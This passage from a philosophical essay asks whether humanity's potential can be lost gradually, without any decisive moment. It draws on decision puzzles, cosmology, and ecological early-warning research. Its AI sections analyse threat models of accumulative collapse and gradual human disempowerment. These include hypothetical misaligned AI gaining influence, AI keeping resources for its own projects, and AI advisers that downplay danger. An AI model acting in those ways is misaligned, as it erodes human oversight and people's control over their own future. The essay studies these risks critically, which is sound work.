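A system can also move slowly towards a sharp boundary. Imagine that a country needs at least 1,000 engineers who understand its power stations, because with fewer it cannot train replacements. It has 3,000 and loses 100 a year. For 20 years it can still rebuild the profession, but in the 21st year the number falls below 1,000 and it no longer can. The country loses no more engineers that year than in any earlier year, and those losses are decisive only because 2,000 engineers have already left. This case technically meets Ord's restriction, since it has a decisive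 event, but someone who wanted to prevent the loss would have to look at all 21 years.

The 114-year run of missed chances has no boundary for better measurement to reveal, and any line drawn through it, such as 50% or 90%, would be a convention. This is therefore the pattern that tests whether a catastrophe needs a decisive moment. Stopping the decline is worth something in every year, but less the longer people wait.

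### Many harmless-looking steps

A decline without a boundary is hard to stop, because there is never an obvious reason to stop at one step and not the next. The philosopher Warren Quinn described the difficulty in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). Someone agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through the body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000, and adjacent settings feel the same. Once a week the wearer may turn the dial up by one in return for $10,000, but may never turn it back. At each setting, another turn seems to bring a large reward for no extra pain. Yet at 1,000 the pain is so bad that the wearer would gladly return all $10 million to be rid of it.

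The wearer's preferences are intransitive, because the wearer prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but prefers 0 to 1,000. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou applied the puzzle to pollution in *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2005). She argued that even a perfectly unified community could ruin its environment. If it values both its health and luxuries whose production causes cancer, each additional month of production may bring large benefits and no noticeable harm. Her explanation does not require the conflict of interests that people usually blame for environmental damage, in which each person gains by polluting and others are harmed.

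One common answer is to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. In the University of Reading's *Why long-term climate choices are hard to make* (2026), the philosopher Luke Elson accepts that any such point is somewhat arbitrary. Elson would take £50,000 for an occasional ache in the arm, but £40,000 or £60,000 would also be reasonable. A 2°C limit on global warming is similar, since the science is not precise enough to rule out a slightly different number. On this view, a threshold can guide action even if it doesn't match a real boundary.

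Planners also need a reason not to move the limit when they reach it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the philosopher Michael Bratman's answer that a rational planner generally avoids changes of plan they will later regret. Someone who abandons one limit because the next step looks harmless will have the same reason to abandon the next limit, and can foresee the result.

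In *The Problem of Self-Torture* (2015), the philosopher Stephen White objects that the planning account cannot explain what goes wrong when nobody made a plan. A wearer who vaguely intends to stop before the pain gets too bad, and never does, has broken no resolution. White discusses a rival account by Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, who argue that the whole pattern of choices can be irrational even if no single choice is. Living without much pain is a vague aim, so no single turn of the dial defeats it, just as no single hour of typing is necessary for writing a book. White instead judges each choice by the plans it would have been reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not anyone adopted them. His solution suits humanity better than the planning account, since humanity has never agreed how much of its potential it is willing to give up.

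If a series of choices can be irrational even though no single choice is, it is at least plausible that a series of losses can be catastrophic even though no single loss is. But Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, deny that every step in Quinn's case could be harmless. If the wearer feels nothing at 0 and agony at 1,000, some turn of the dial must change how the wearer feels, or at least the probability of feeling a certain way. For example, a turn might reduce the chance of feeling no discomfort at a given moment from 82% to 81%. That difference is easy to miss when comparing adjacent settings, but it is still a harm. Voorhoeve and Binmore argue that people treat such small differences as zero and decide on the money alone. They expect rational people to revise their preferences once they see where these choices lead.

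A simple average supports them. If the agony at setting 1,000 is as bad as losing $20 million, the thousand turns do an average of $20,000 worth of harm each, twice the $10,000 payment. Some turns must therefore do more harm than the payment makes up for. This assumes that pain can be expressed in money and added up, which someone who shares Quinn's intuitions may reject.

Their reply is convincing about the size of the steps, but it does not show that any step is decisive. A year in which humanity loses 2% of its expected value looks harmless only in comparison with the whole. On Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, the first such year is equivalent to losing 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> lives, or 200,000 times the loss of a century from which humanity fully recovers. Dozens of later years would be almost as bad.

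### The part of the universe within reach

The expansion of space, for example, is already causing a steady and permanent loss of galaxies within our reach. It carries distant galaxies away from Earth so fast that a spacecraft leaving now could never catch them, even at almost the speed of light. Ord's paper *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) works out how this limits what a spacefaring civilisation could achieve. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the loss at about one part in five billion each year. That is roughly four galaxies a year if about 20 billion are still within reach, the figure Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) use in *No Easy Eutopia*.

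If the value of the future is proportional to the resources people can reach, and the expansion of space keeps putting the same fraction of the remaining resources out of reach each year, half of that value will be gone in about 3.5 billion years and 90% in about 11.5 billion. A definition that allowed the future's value to be compared between any two dates would therefore seem to count the expansion of space as an existential catastrophe, though few people would call it one.

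Part of the explanation is that nobody can prevent the expansion. An estimate of expected value that accounts for physics already includes it, so the estimate does not fall as galaxies move out of reach at the predicted rate. It falls only if people set out later than expected. But avoidable delay does not seem catastrophic either. Waiting a century loses about one part in 50 million, so the delay is worth accepting if it reduces the risk of losing everything by more than 0.000002 percentage points. Ord therefore rejects a strategy of haste.

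The judgement would change if the loss were fast. Suppose the reachable universe shrank by 2% a year, a hundred million times faster than it does. Postponing space travel by 35 years would then put half of what humanity could have reached out of reach, and postponing it by 114 years would do the same to nine tenths. Most people who care about those resources would call an avoidable delay of that length a catastrophe, although no single year was decisive. The actual case therefore gives no reason to exclude gradual losses in general, but it does show that a definition needs some limit on how long the loss can take, or a requirement that people could have acted differently.

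Someone who thinks a flourishing solar system would be nearly as good as a flourishing universe would not consider the disappearance of distant galaxies much of a loss, whether it happened quickly or slowly.

### Whether the future is all or nothing

Thresholds would matter less if Dichotomy were true, that is, if every likely future were either splendid or nearly worthless. The assumption supports Bostrom's rule of thumb "Maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk*, which the philosopher William MacAskill co-wrote, considers three reasons for believing in Dichotomy and rejects each:

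- Any reasonably good civilisation might eventually converge on the best way to live. But an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid hearing the arguments.
- Value might have a low ceiling, so that most futures in which humanity survives would come close to it. But it is much less plausible that badness has a limit, and a range of terrible futures would then extend far below zero.
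- The best uses of resources might be a thousand times better than almost all other likely uses. The essay is agnostic about this, but argues that a division of resources among different groups could still produce intermediate totals.

The essay also argues that someone who gives some credence to Dichotomy and some to a smoother spread of outcomes should, on average, expect some intermediate ones. The exception is if the best futures would be far better on the theories that support Dichotomy, because those theories would then dominate the average.

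Dichotomy can hold to different degrees. *How binary is longterm value?* models this with a family of probability distributions, all with a mean of half the best possible value. A single parameter sets how binary the future is. If the parameter is 1, every value is equally likely, and the future has an 80% chance of being worth between a tenth and nine tenths of the best. This chance falls to 19% at 0.1 and to 2% at 0.01. Nobody has evidence that would determine the parameter's value, so the model clarifies the disagreement about how binary the future is but doesn't settle it.

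Even if Dichotomy held perfectly, there might be no decisive moment. In the 114-year example, the future is worth either 100 or 0, yet the chance of the good outcome declines in small steps. All-or-nothing outcomes make futures easy to classify once they have happened, even if the odds shifted gradually beforehand.

Without Dichotomy, potential can also be lost slowly as the likely future itself becomes worse. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a future's value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so that failure in one ruins the total. In their toy model, each of five factors is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03, and even the best future in a thousand scores about 0.48. If one factor declined by 2% a year while the other four stayed the same, the total would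 also decline by 2% a year and lose 90% of its value in 114 years.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that the model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. A future can also score low without being miserable. A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* notes that a world radically better than today's might still achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

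Moorhouse and MacAskill use thresholds themselves, calling a future "near-best" if it has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future and "mostly-great" if it has at least 50%. But they deny that the 50% threshold is special. By their measure, an improvement from 10% to 20% is worth as much as one from 45% to 55%. *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes a much lower threshold for what deserves attention. It calls an event a "grand challenge" if the decisions surrounding it change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. A single year of the 2% decline would be twenty times that threshold, although no such year would count as an existential catastrophe.

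Some readers of *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the essay, thought it attacked too strong a claim. One proposed a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most ways of locking in a worse future would leave less than 10% of the value otherwise possible. Most lock-ins worth worrying about would then be existential catastrophes, and Maxipok could still be a good rule of thumb despite ignoring the exceptions. This defence is reasonable, but the 10% figure rests on intuition.

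Another reader argued that dividing the universe among many groups could make surviving futures more alike. If two groups each have an even chance of using their share well, the total value could easily be 0%, 50% or 100% of the best possible. With 10,000 independent groups, it would almost always be within two percentage points of 50%, and survival until the division would matter most. The argument requires the groups' fates to be independent. A slow decline in values or institutions before the groups separated would affect all of them, so averaging across groups would not cancel it out.

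## Two accounts of slow loss through AI

Writers on AI risk have described two ways in which humanity could lose its potential through many small steps. In one, harms from AI weaken society until a shock makes it collapse. In the other, institutions that no longer need people gradually stop serving them, without any collapse. The two are easy to confuse, as in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which has a single category for "gradual or accumulative" loss of control, defined by small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. Its example is AI taking over paid work until people cannot afford to live, which requires no critical event. The two accounts give different reasons why the loss would be permanent, so evidence for one may not support the other.

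### Accumulated harms and a trigger

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or leaves humanity in unrecoverable decline. The standard example is a superintelligent system, far more capable than any person, whose only goal is to make paperclips. It seizes resources because they help with almost any goal, and each gain makes it harder to stop. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions from many AI systems, none of which has to be superintelligent, build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse.

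Kasirzadeh explains the build-up with systems analysis, the study of how the connected parts of a whole affect one another. It follows a disturbance through four steps:

1. Something small goes wrong, such as a software bug or corrupted data in one AI model.
2. The effect spreads along existing connections, as when a trading error sets off a chain of automated responses in financial markets.
3. Effects amplify one another. One system's errors become another system's inputs, or return to their source and grow with each cycle.
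4. The whole reaches a critical threshold, where a small push causes a large and abrupt change.

A superintelligence could disrupt every part of the economy, politics and the military on its own. Ordinary AI systems would each disrupt only some parts, and the danger would come from these disruptions interacting while society became less able to correct them. For example, governments might increase surveillance, citizens might resist, and governments might respond with still more surveillance as democratic institutions weaken.

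Kasirzadeh's main illustration is a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. A universal basic income has fallen short, partly because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. AI-generated fabrications have made rational public debate almost impossible, and people censor themselves because they expect surveillance. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Networks of hijacked household devices can attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.

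Civilisation survives all this until an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, and riots follow. People who have learned to distrust every source of information cannot agree how to restore order. AI systems in healthcare and communications also begin to fail, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The scenario has a decisive moment, the cyberattack, so it partly fits Ord's view, which restricts existential catastrophes to single decisive events. Kasirzadeh disagrees about the cause, because the same attack would have done far less damage to a healthier society. As an example with invented figures, suppose a society can at first absorb a shock of 100 units. Each year, AI-related harms reduce this capacity by 5 units and repairs restore 2. The society could survive a shock of 40 units at any time in the first 20 years,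 but a year later it could collapse under the same shock.

Becoming this fragile is not yet a point of no return, because people might rebuild their defences before a shock arrives. If capacity had sunk to 30 units and a determined effort could raise it by 2 a year, they would need five years to return to 40. With a 10% chance of a 40-unit shock each year, they would have a 59% chance of avoiding one for that long. The point of no return would come when that chance fell below an acceptable level, or when the shock struck.

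Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative hypothesis shows a critical threshold but gives no value for it. She writes that setting one would require risk assessment, historical precedents, expert judgement and regular updating. She also considers the objection that the accumulative model is too complex to make useful predictions, and replies that its complexity is realistic and gives people a reason to monitor how harms combine. But until somebody estimates the threshold, the hypothesis gives people monitoring those harms no way to judge what level is dangerous or how close society is to failing.

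The collapse is supposed to make the loss permanent, but this step has the least support. Distrust, war and broken infrastructure explain why an emergency response might fail, but not why the survivors' descendants could not rebuild over the following centuries, which is what Bostrom asks of any story of permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh responds to a related objection, that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She argues that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere.

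Interconnection makes a global collapse more plausible and might leave no intact neighbours to help, but it does not show that recovery would be impossible. Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker reading of the hypothesis, in which the risk is catastrophic rather than existential. The 2040 scenario supports that reading much better.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss that could occur while the economy grows and public services improve. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people deliberately steer these systems by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it is mainly because the systems cannot work without people. According to *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and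 Flinches*, the systems should therefore be expected to serve people less once human thinking is no longer useful to them.

In the economy, people matter both as workers and as customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and labour's share of output has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because the customer has earned some too. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved into others. AI could compete with people in almost all mental work, which would leave them few other tasks to move into.

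Firms would have strong reasons to let this happen, because those that kept people in charge of decisions would lose business to faster competitors. Workers would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make employers rely on AI sooner. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. By then, strikes would threaten nobody, and boycotts would have little effect because people would have little money to withhold.

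Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as competing variants of beliefs and customs that need human hosts to survive and spread. Harmful ideas can thrive for a long time, but those that ruined their communities usually disappeared with them. If AI systems produced, selected and passed on most of culture, an idea could spread widely while harming the people who held it, or before societies had learned to resist it.

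They give the small early example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 sometimes adopted a volatile and occasionally hostile persona that called itself Sydney. Users published their conversations with it, these entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. The persona did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it so easily.

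States need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues fear a future in which governments resemble "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and can afford to pay less attention to their citizens. A government that taxed the profits of AI companies might be in a similar position. It could also use AI to watch the population and operate weapons. Today even a totalitarian regime needs human police and soldiers, who may refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt.

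The rentier states are evidence that governments can become less responsive when they need their citizens' money less. They are weaker evidence for a permanent loss, because these states still depend on human officials and soldiers. No state has yet operated without both, so the claim of permanence rests on extrapolation from the historical cases.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may live well on investments or state payments while AI systems direct a growing share of the world's resources. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because markets stop supplying what they need. Kulveit and colleagues regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of potential, since humanity could no longer direct the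 economy towards its own goals.

### Why the slide might be hard to reverse

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state can influence each other for harm as easily as for good, so a healthy state won't necessarily correct a failing economy, and a healthy culture won't necessarily restrain the state. Tobacco companies, for instance, spent decades using their wealth to shape government policy and public attitudes. Companies that profited from replacing people could do the same, and use the resulting laws and attitudes to grow richer still.

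A remedy in one system can also weaken people's position in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This relieves poverty, but citizens who once funded the state now depend on it, and officials who want more revenue have less reason to help citizens prosper. Giving the government power over AI-made culture would carry a similar risk, because it could influence what voters believe. Meanwhile, competition would push firms and states to hand more decisions to AI, even if no AI system sought power.

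Kulveit and colleagues call the likely result "effectively irreversible" because the loss weakens the means of reversing it. Votes, strikes, refusals to obey and the threat of revolt all become weaker as people become less necessary. Laws that limit AI might slow the process, but they would also reduce AI's economic benefits, so firms and countries would have a growing incentive to evade them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such laws to be mostly stopgaps. The process resembles the earlier model in which a system's health stays the same while the help available to it shrinks.

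Job losses alone would not make the change permanent. A government that still answered to voters could redistribute income, restrict AI or reserve certain decisions for people. The case for permanence rests mainly on a later step, when rulers or automated institutions can enforce decisions without human cooperation and nobody outside can compel them to change. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect reversal to become harder, but they do not say when that step would happen or identify a point of no return. They list the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised as an open research question, and they think people can still intervene now.

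### Owners, voters and their AI advisers

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts show society sliding towards disaster almost without opposition, with feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back. Yet new technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811–1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters used a strike to demand rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička expects AI to produce similar conflicts, which could change or reverse its course.

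The criticism is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram includes temporary recoveries and who describes society's ability to correct itself as diminishing over time. People can also resist without reversing the loss. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-assisted policing to make revolt even harder.

Jedlička has a stronger point about differences between countries. The European Union, with its tradition of regulation and social insurance, might handle job losses very differently from the United States or China. A country where people kept their influence could show others that it was possible, and might help them recover. Kulveit and colleagues fear that such a country would fall behind in economic competition, leaving the most power in places where people had the least say. Their claim that the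 loss would be global therefore depends on how far such countries would fall behind, which neither side has measured.

A different objection is that most people could lose influence, but not everyone would. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that when wages disappear, income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. AI systems could invest for them, and if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. Truthful AI advisers would warn them if they were about to lose power, and they would be few enough to agree on how to prevent it. The post guesses that, with alignment solved, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

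If this objection is right, people who had lived on wages could pass a point of no return, unable to regain their influence by themselves, while the owners could still choose to share power. Whether such a world counted as an existential catastrophe would depend on what the owners were likely to do with it.

In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors replied that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might fail to solve problems that require collective action. If several small states in an arms race each had an AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate a settlement, but they might also compete to make binding threats, or reject a power-sharing agreement for fear that a cleverer rival would exploit it. The co-author was unsure which was more likely, and said it depended on whether cooperation becomes easier or harder as everyone gets smarter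 together.

The co-author also compared people to monkeys who own a forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have sincere human advocates, but companies and governments keep bidding for the land or taxing it, and the advocates cannot create wealth as fast as humans who work for themselves. Eventually even monkeys with investments have to sell their land, and rent then bankrupts them. The analogy shows how owners might lose out, but it assumes that independent AI systems can accumulate wealth of their own, which is the point in dispute. David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper and took part in the discussion, accepted that AI agents loyal to a person or organisation would at some point start working on the problem for them.

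Some losses of influence might happen only once. In a LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one participant quoted an argument by Paul Christiano. If people control 99% of the world's resources but use only a tenth of them to influence the long-term future, while misaligned AI uses all of its 1%, the AI ends up with roughly 10% of the influence over that future. People keep most of their influence unless the gap continues to widen.

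AI systems' share of wealth could keep rising if their wealth grew faster than human wealth every year. Suppose, with invented rates, that AI-controlled wealth grew by 5% a year and human wealth by 3%. Starting from 1% of the total, the AI systems would hold half after about 239 years. People could stop this at any time before then by saving more or taxing AI wealth, provided that they still controlled the laws. Whether the loss is permanent therefore depends more on what people can do about the trend than on the trend itself.

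Another participant on LessWrong argued that complete disempowerment was unlikely as long as certain safeguards held, including that AI systems would not receive strong legal rights before people were confident that the systems were aligned. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that serious disempowerment could occur without any of the safeguards failing completely, and expected the one against AI rights to weaken first. The critic still asked why voters would put up with this, and what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that people were starving while the country built gold statues for AI gods. The critic also could not see how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and asked for a story, plausible at every step, in which power ended up with AI systems instead of shareholders or dictators.

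The point about voters is strongest against absolute disempowerment, because hunger would give people an obvious reason to organise. It is weaker against relative disempowerment, because people with comfortable incomes might see no reason to support a costly change of course, even if they were losing the ability to make one.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* sets out a version of slow loss that its writer finds more convincing than expected. In it, about 20 leading companies and several rival blocs develop AI that does not seek power but does not fully serve its users either. Businesses gain by using it, and people adopt beliefs that justify this. They decide that an AI system may as well keep some resources for its own projects, and they prefer advisers who play down the danger. People who insist on truthful advice become a shrinking minority.

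This version works only if AI remains somewhat misaligned for a long time. According to the post, that probably would not happen, because people could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. If those systems were reliable enough to make progress, each improvement would help with the next. Another argument in the post is that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and use AI to respond. Both arguments assume that people's ability to correct problems grows faster than the danger, but Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that ability as the danger grows.

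### What would count as permanent

Researchers who write about "loss of control" over AI often disagree about whether the term implies that people cannot regain it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that the International AI Safety Report requires the absence of a clear path to regaining control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. They plotted 12 scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence, and proposed three degrees:

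- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but containment remains possible, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as when humanity becomes extinct.

On this scale, Kasirzadeh's 2040 collapse would be bounded if survivors could eventually restore control, and could be strict only if they could not. Gradual disempowerment is harder to place. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their report because of its uncertain nature, and they use economic impact as a proxy to plot scenarios. That proxy would not capture a permanent loss of human influence during an economic boom.

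Stix and colleagues also describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough resources and permissions to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. They think society will probably reach this state and would then have to keep preventing a loss of control indefinitely. This resembles Heitzig and colleagues' backwater, where conditions remain acceptable only as long as management never stops. Society would still have control, but it might be unable to return to a world in which a serious malfunction was harmless.

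*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) begins by defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. To have control, people must be able to change their goals, notice what is happening, decide and intervene, and they need enough capacity to overcome obstacles. The parts of the system they use must also pursue compatible goals. Control is a matter of degree, and it depends on who is supposed to have it and at what level.

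A hospital that lets AI write its staff rota illustrates the levels. The managers no longer decide who works on Tuesday, but they may have more control over patient care if the rota is better. They keep that control as long as they can notice a dangerous shortage, change the instructions and put human planners back in charge. If they lose those abilities and cannot regain them, their loss of control is permanent, whether or not an AI system has gained any control of its own.

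Many such decisions can be reversible individually but not all at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals would each need five planners to do without AI, and only 2,000 trained planners remain. Any 400 hospitals could switch back, but the other 600 would have to wait until somebody had trained 3,000 more. That might take a few years, a serious delay but not a permanent loss. Recovery would be much harder if nobody remained who could teach the work.

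A permanent loss of control would not necessarily destroy humanity's potential. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI might make better decisions for them. In that case, an irreversible handover could lead to a very good future. But if people had misjudged the AI, they could not correct the mistake, so making a handover irreversible requires much stronger evidence than delegating a task that people can take back.

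Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that people had so far delegated only a small share of economic choices to automated systems, in areas such as product recommendation, trading and logistics. That share could grow through many separate decisions. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* notes that the process is "gradual" compared with a sudden takeover, but might take only a few years.

But the share of work that AI does does not measure whether people could take that work back. If AI writes nine tenths of a software company's code, the engineers might be able to resume coding, though more slowly, or they might have come to depend on AI to understand the code. The measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as AI's share of economic output and of major corporate decisions, have the same limitation.

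A trial without AI would be more informative because it would show how long people needed to restore the work, how much that cost and whether they could still do it properly. A company that had delegated 90% of its work but could restore it within a month would have lost less recoverability than one that had delegated 30% and no longer employed anyone who understood the work.

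## Why slow loss is hard to notice in time

Like a company that relies on AI, a lake, a fishery or an ocean current can look normal while its ability to recover declines. For about twenty years, ecologists and climate scientists have searched for signs of this decline in the small fluctuations that every system shows. These signs are called early warning signals, measurable changes that come before a tipping point. They exist, but they often come late, and some collapses happen without any.

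### Slower recovery from small shocks

A stable system returns to its usual condition after a small shock, as a lake does after a hot week. Near many kinds of tipping point, the forces that pull it back weaken and each return takes longer, which researchers call critical slowing down. The next shock arrives before the effects of the last one have faded, so the effects add up and the fluctuations grow. The fluctuations also last longer, which makes the system "more similar to its own past" (Gsell, 2016).

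*Anticipating critical transitions* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) explains that researchers can measure the slowing directly by disturbing a system and timing its recovery. They can also infer it from larger fluctuations (rising variance) and from a stronger correlation between each measurement and the one before (rising autocorrelation).

The earlier model of a system's health, which tips at a steady harmful pressure of about 0.085, shows how large these effects can be. The table shows results from this model with small random shocks added, equally strong in every row.

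| Pressure | Health | Time for half of a shock to fade | Autocorrelation (one unit of time apart) | Size of fluctuations (no pressure = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.040 | 0.93 | 1.4 | 0.62 | 1.2 |
| 0.080 | 0.80 | 5.0 | 0.87 | 2.2 |
| 0.084 | 0.76 | 13 | 0.95 | 3.6 |

At a pressure of 0.08, health has declined by only a fifth, but recovery takes five times as long as it did without pressure. Most of the change comes near the tipping point. At 0.04, almost halfway there, the fluctuations are only 20% larger. An observer needs roughly 120 independent measurements from before a rise of that size and another 120 from after it to distinguish it from chance, which would take 240 years with an annual fish survey.

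### Collapses without a warning

Some systems collapse although nothing in them has weakened beforehand. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), by the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings, lists three kinds of sudden change that the usual indicators cannot be expected to reveal:

- A large outside shock, such as a sudden jump in fishing, pushes the system over a boundary.
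- An unlucky run of ordinary fluctuations carries it over.
- The pressure on the system rises so quickly or irregularly that no gradual trend has time to appear.

A collapse caused by chance has to happen fast, because the system is pulled back whenever it moves slowly. According to *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), any warning and any response would have to be equally fast.

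A system slowly approaching a tipping point may show nothing unusual in the quantity researchers measure. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) demonstrated this in fairly simple ecological models in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*. Recovery slows only after shocks that change one particular combination of variables, such as a certain ratio of young to adult animals, while the effects of other shocks fade as quickly as before. To choose the right variable, researchers need detailed knowledge of how the system collapses, which they often gain only after it has collapsed.

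The theory also applies only to losses that involve a tipping point. In the earlier example of humanity missing a small chance every year for 114 years, no restoring force weakens, so there is no reason for fluctuations to grow. A shrinking reserve, such as the number of hospital planners who could still plan without AI, can be equally hard to notice because nobody needs it on an ordinary day.

### Ten years late or 45 years early

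An early warning helps only if people can react in the time that remains, a condition Lenton and colleagues express in their reaction-time formula. In *Turning back from the brink*, Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009) used a computer model of a fishery to study whether warning signals come early enough for managers to prevent a collapse. According to *Early Warning Signals for Critical Transitions*, the model grew out of a series of experiments on whole lakes.

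In the model, a large predatory fish eats a smaller fish, which also eats the predator's young. This produces two self-sustaining regimes. When predators are plentiful, they keep the smaller fish scarce, so most of their own young survive. When predators are scarce, the smaller fish multiply and eat so many of the young that the predators stay scarce.

Two human activities can push the lake from the first regime to the second. Anglers remove adult predators, and people who build along the shore remove the fallen trees where young predators hide. Managers can restrict angling almost at once, but a wooded shoreline takes decades to restore.

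This difference in speed determined when managers had to act. Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009) reports that when angling caused the shift, managers could still prevent a permanent change ten years after the shift had begun, but when shoreline development caused it, they had to start restoring the habitat at least 45 years before the shift began.

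The indicators rose sharply only once the shift was under way. Managers who could restrict angling still had some time if they acted very quickly, but those who had to restore the shoreline got the warning at least 45 years too late. Better instruments would not have helped the shoreline managers much unless they could detect a far smaller change.

The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning back from the brink* (2010) summarises two recommendations from the work. Researchers should try to define a critical level for each indicator at which managers act, instead of waiting for the indicator to change. Governments need faster ways of deciding, because by the time people can see the damage it is often too late to prevent the shift. The periods of ten and 45 years come from one model and would differ in a real lake, but the order of events should hold more widely, since the table above shows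 the same late rise in a much simpler system.

### Experiments on whole lakes

Researchers have also caused such shifts deliberately. In the experiment described in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) added largemouth bass, a predator, to a lake full of small plankton-eating fish. The lake had only 39 adult bass at first, and they added 12 in 2008 and 30 more in 2009. For comparison, they monitored a neighbouring lake that bass already dominated. Both lakes had the same weather, so a change in only one was unlikely to have an outside cause.

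The added bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake contained about 1,300 young bass. The small fish began to gather in shoals, probably to avoid the predators, and their numbers fell. By about mid-August 2010, the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of plankton.

Floating sensors measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, every five minutes. In the summer of 2009, its fluctuations grew much larger than those in the comparison lake, and its rate of recovery from small disturbances fell close to zero. These signals appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing.

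That is encouraging, but a warning that comes before a shift is complete may still come too late to stop it. Carpenter and colleagues did not test whether anyone could have reversed the change after detecting it. They also acknowledge that they had created ideal conditions, with slow pressure, frequent measurements and a comparison lake. Carpenter cautions in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* that intense, continuous monitoring may be impractical for many threatened ecosystems.

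In an experiment published in 2017, Michael Pace and colleagues tested whether acting on early warnings could stop an algal bloom. They gradually added nutrients to one lake to cause a bloom, and decided in advance which readings would make them stop. A second lake received no nutrients, and a third received them throughout. According to the University of Virginia, the warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom. After the researchers stopped adding nutrients to the first lake, its algae declined quickly and it came to resemble the second lake, while a large bloom formed in the third.

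The experiment shows that people can act on a warning in time, at least in a small lake. The water had already turned green by the time the algae peaked, so the researchers reversed a bloom rather than preventing one. They were also adding the nutrients themselves, so they could stop immediately. Farmers and cities upstream of a lake would take much longer to stop, and nutrients already in the soil could keep washing out for years.

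The length of the warning also varies greatly. *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) examined enriched lakes over six lake-years, counting each lake in each year separately. Blooms occurred in five of the six, and the warnings came between 1 and 61 days ahead. A one-day warning would be too short for someone who needs a week to respond.

### False alarms

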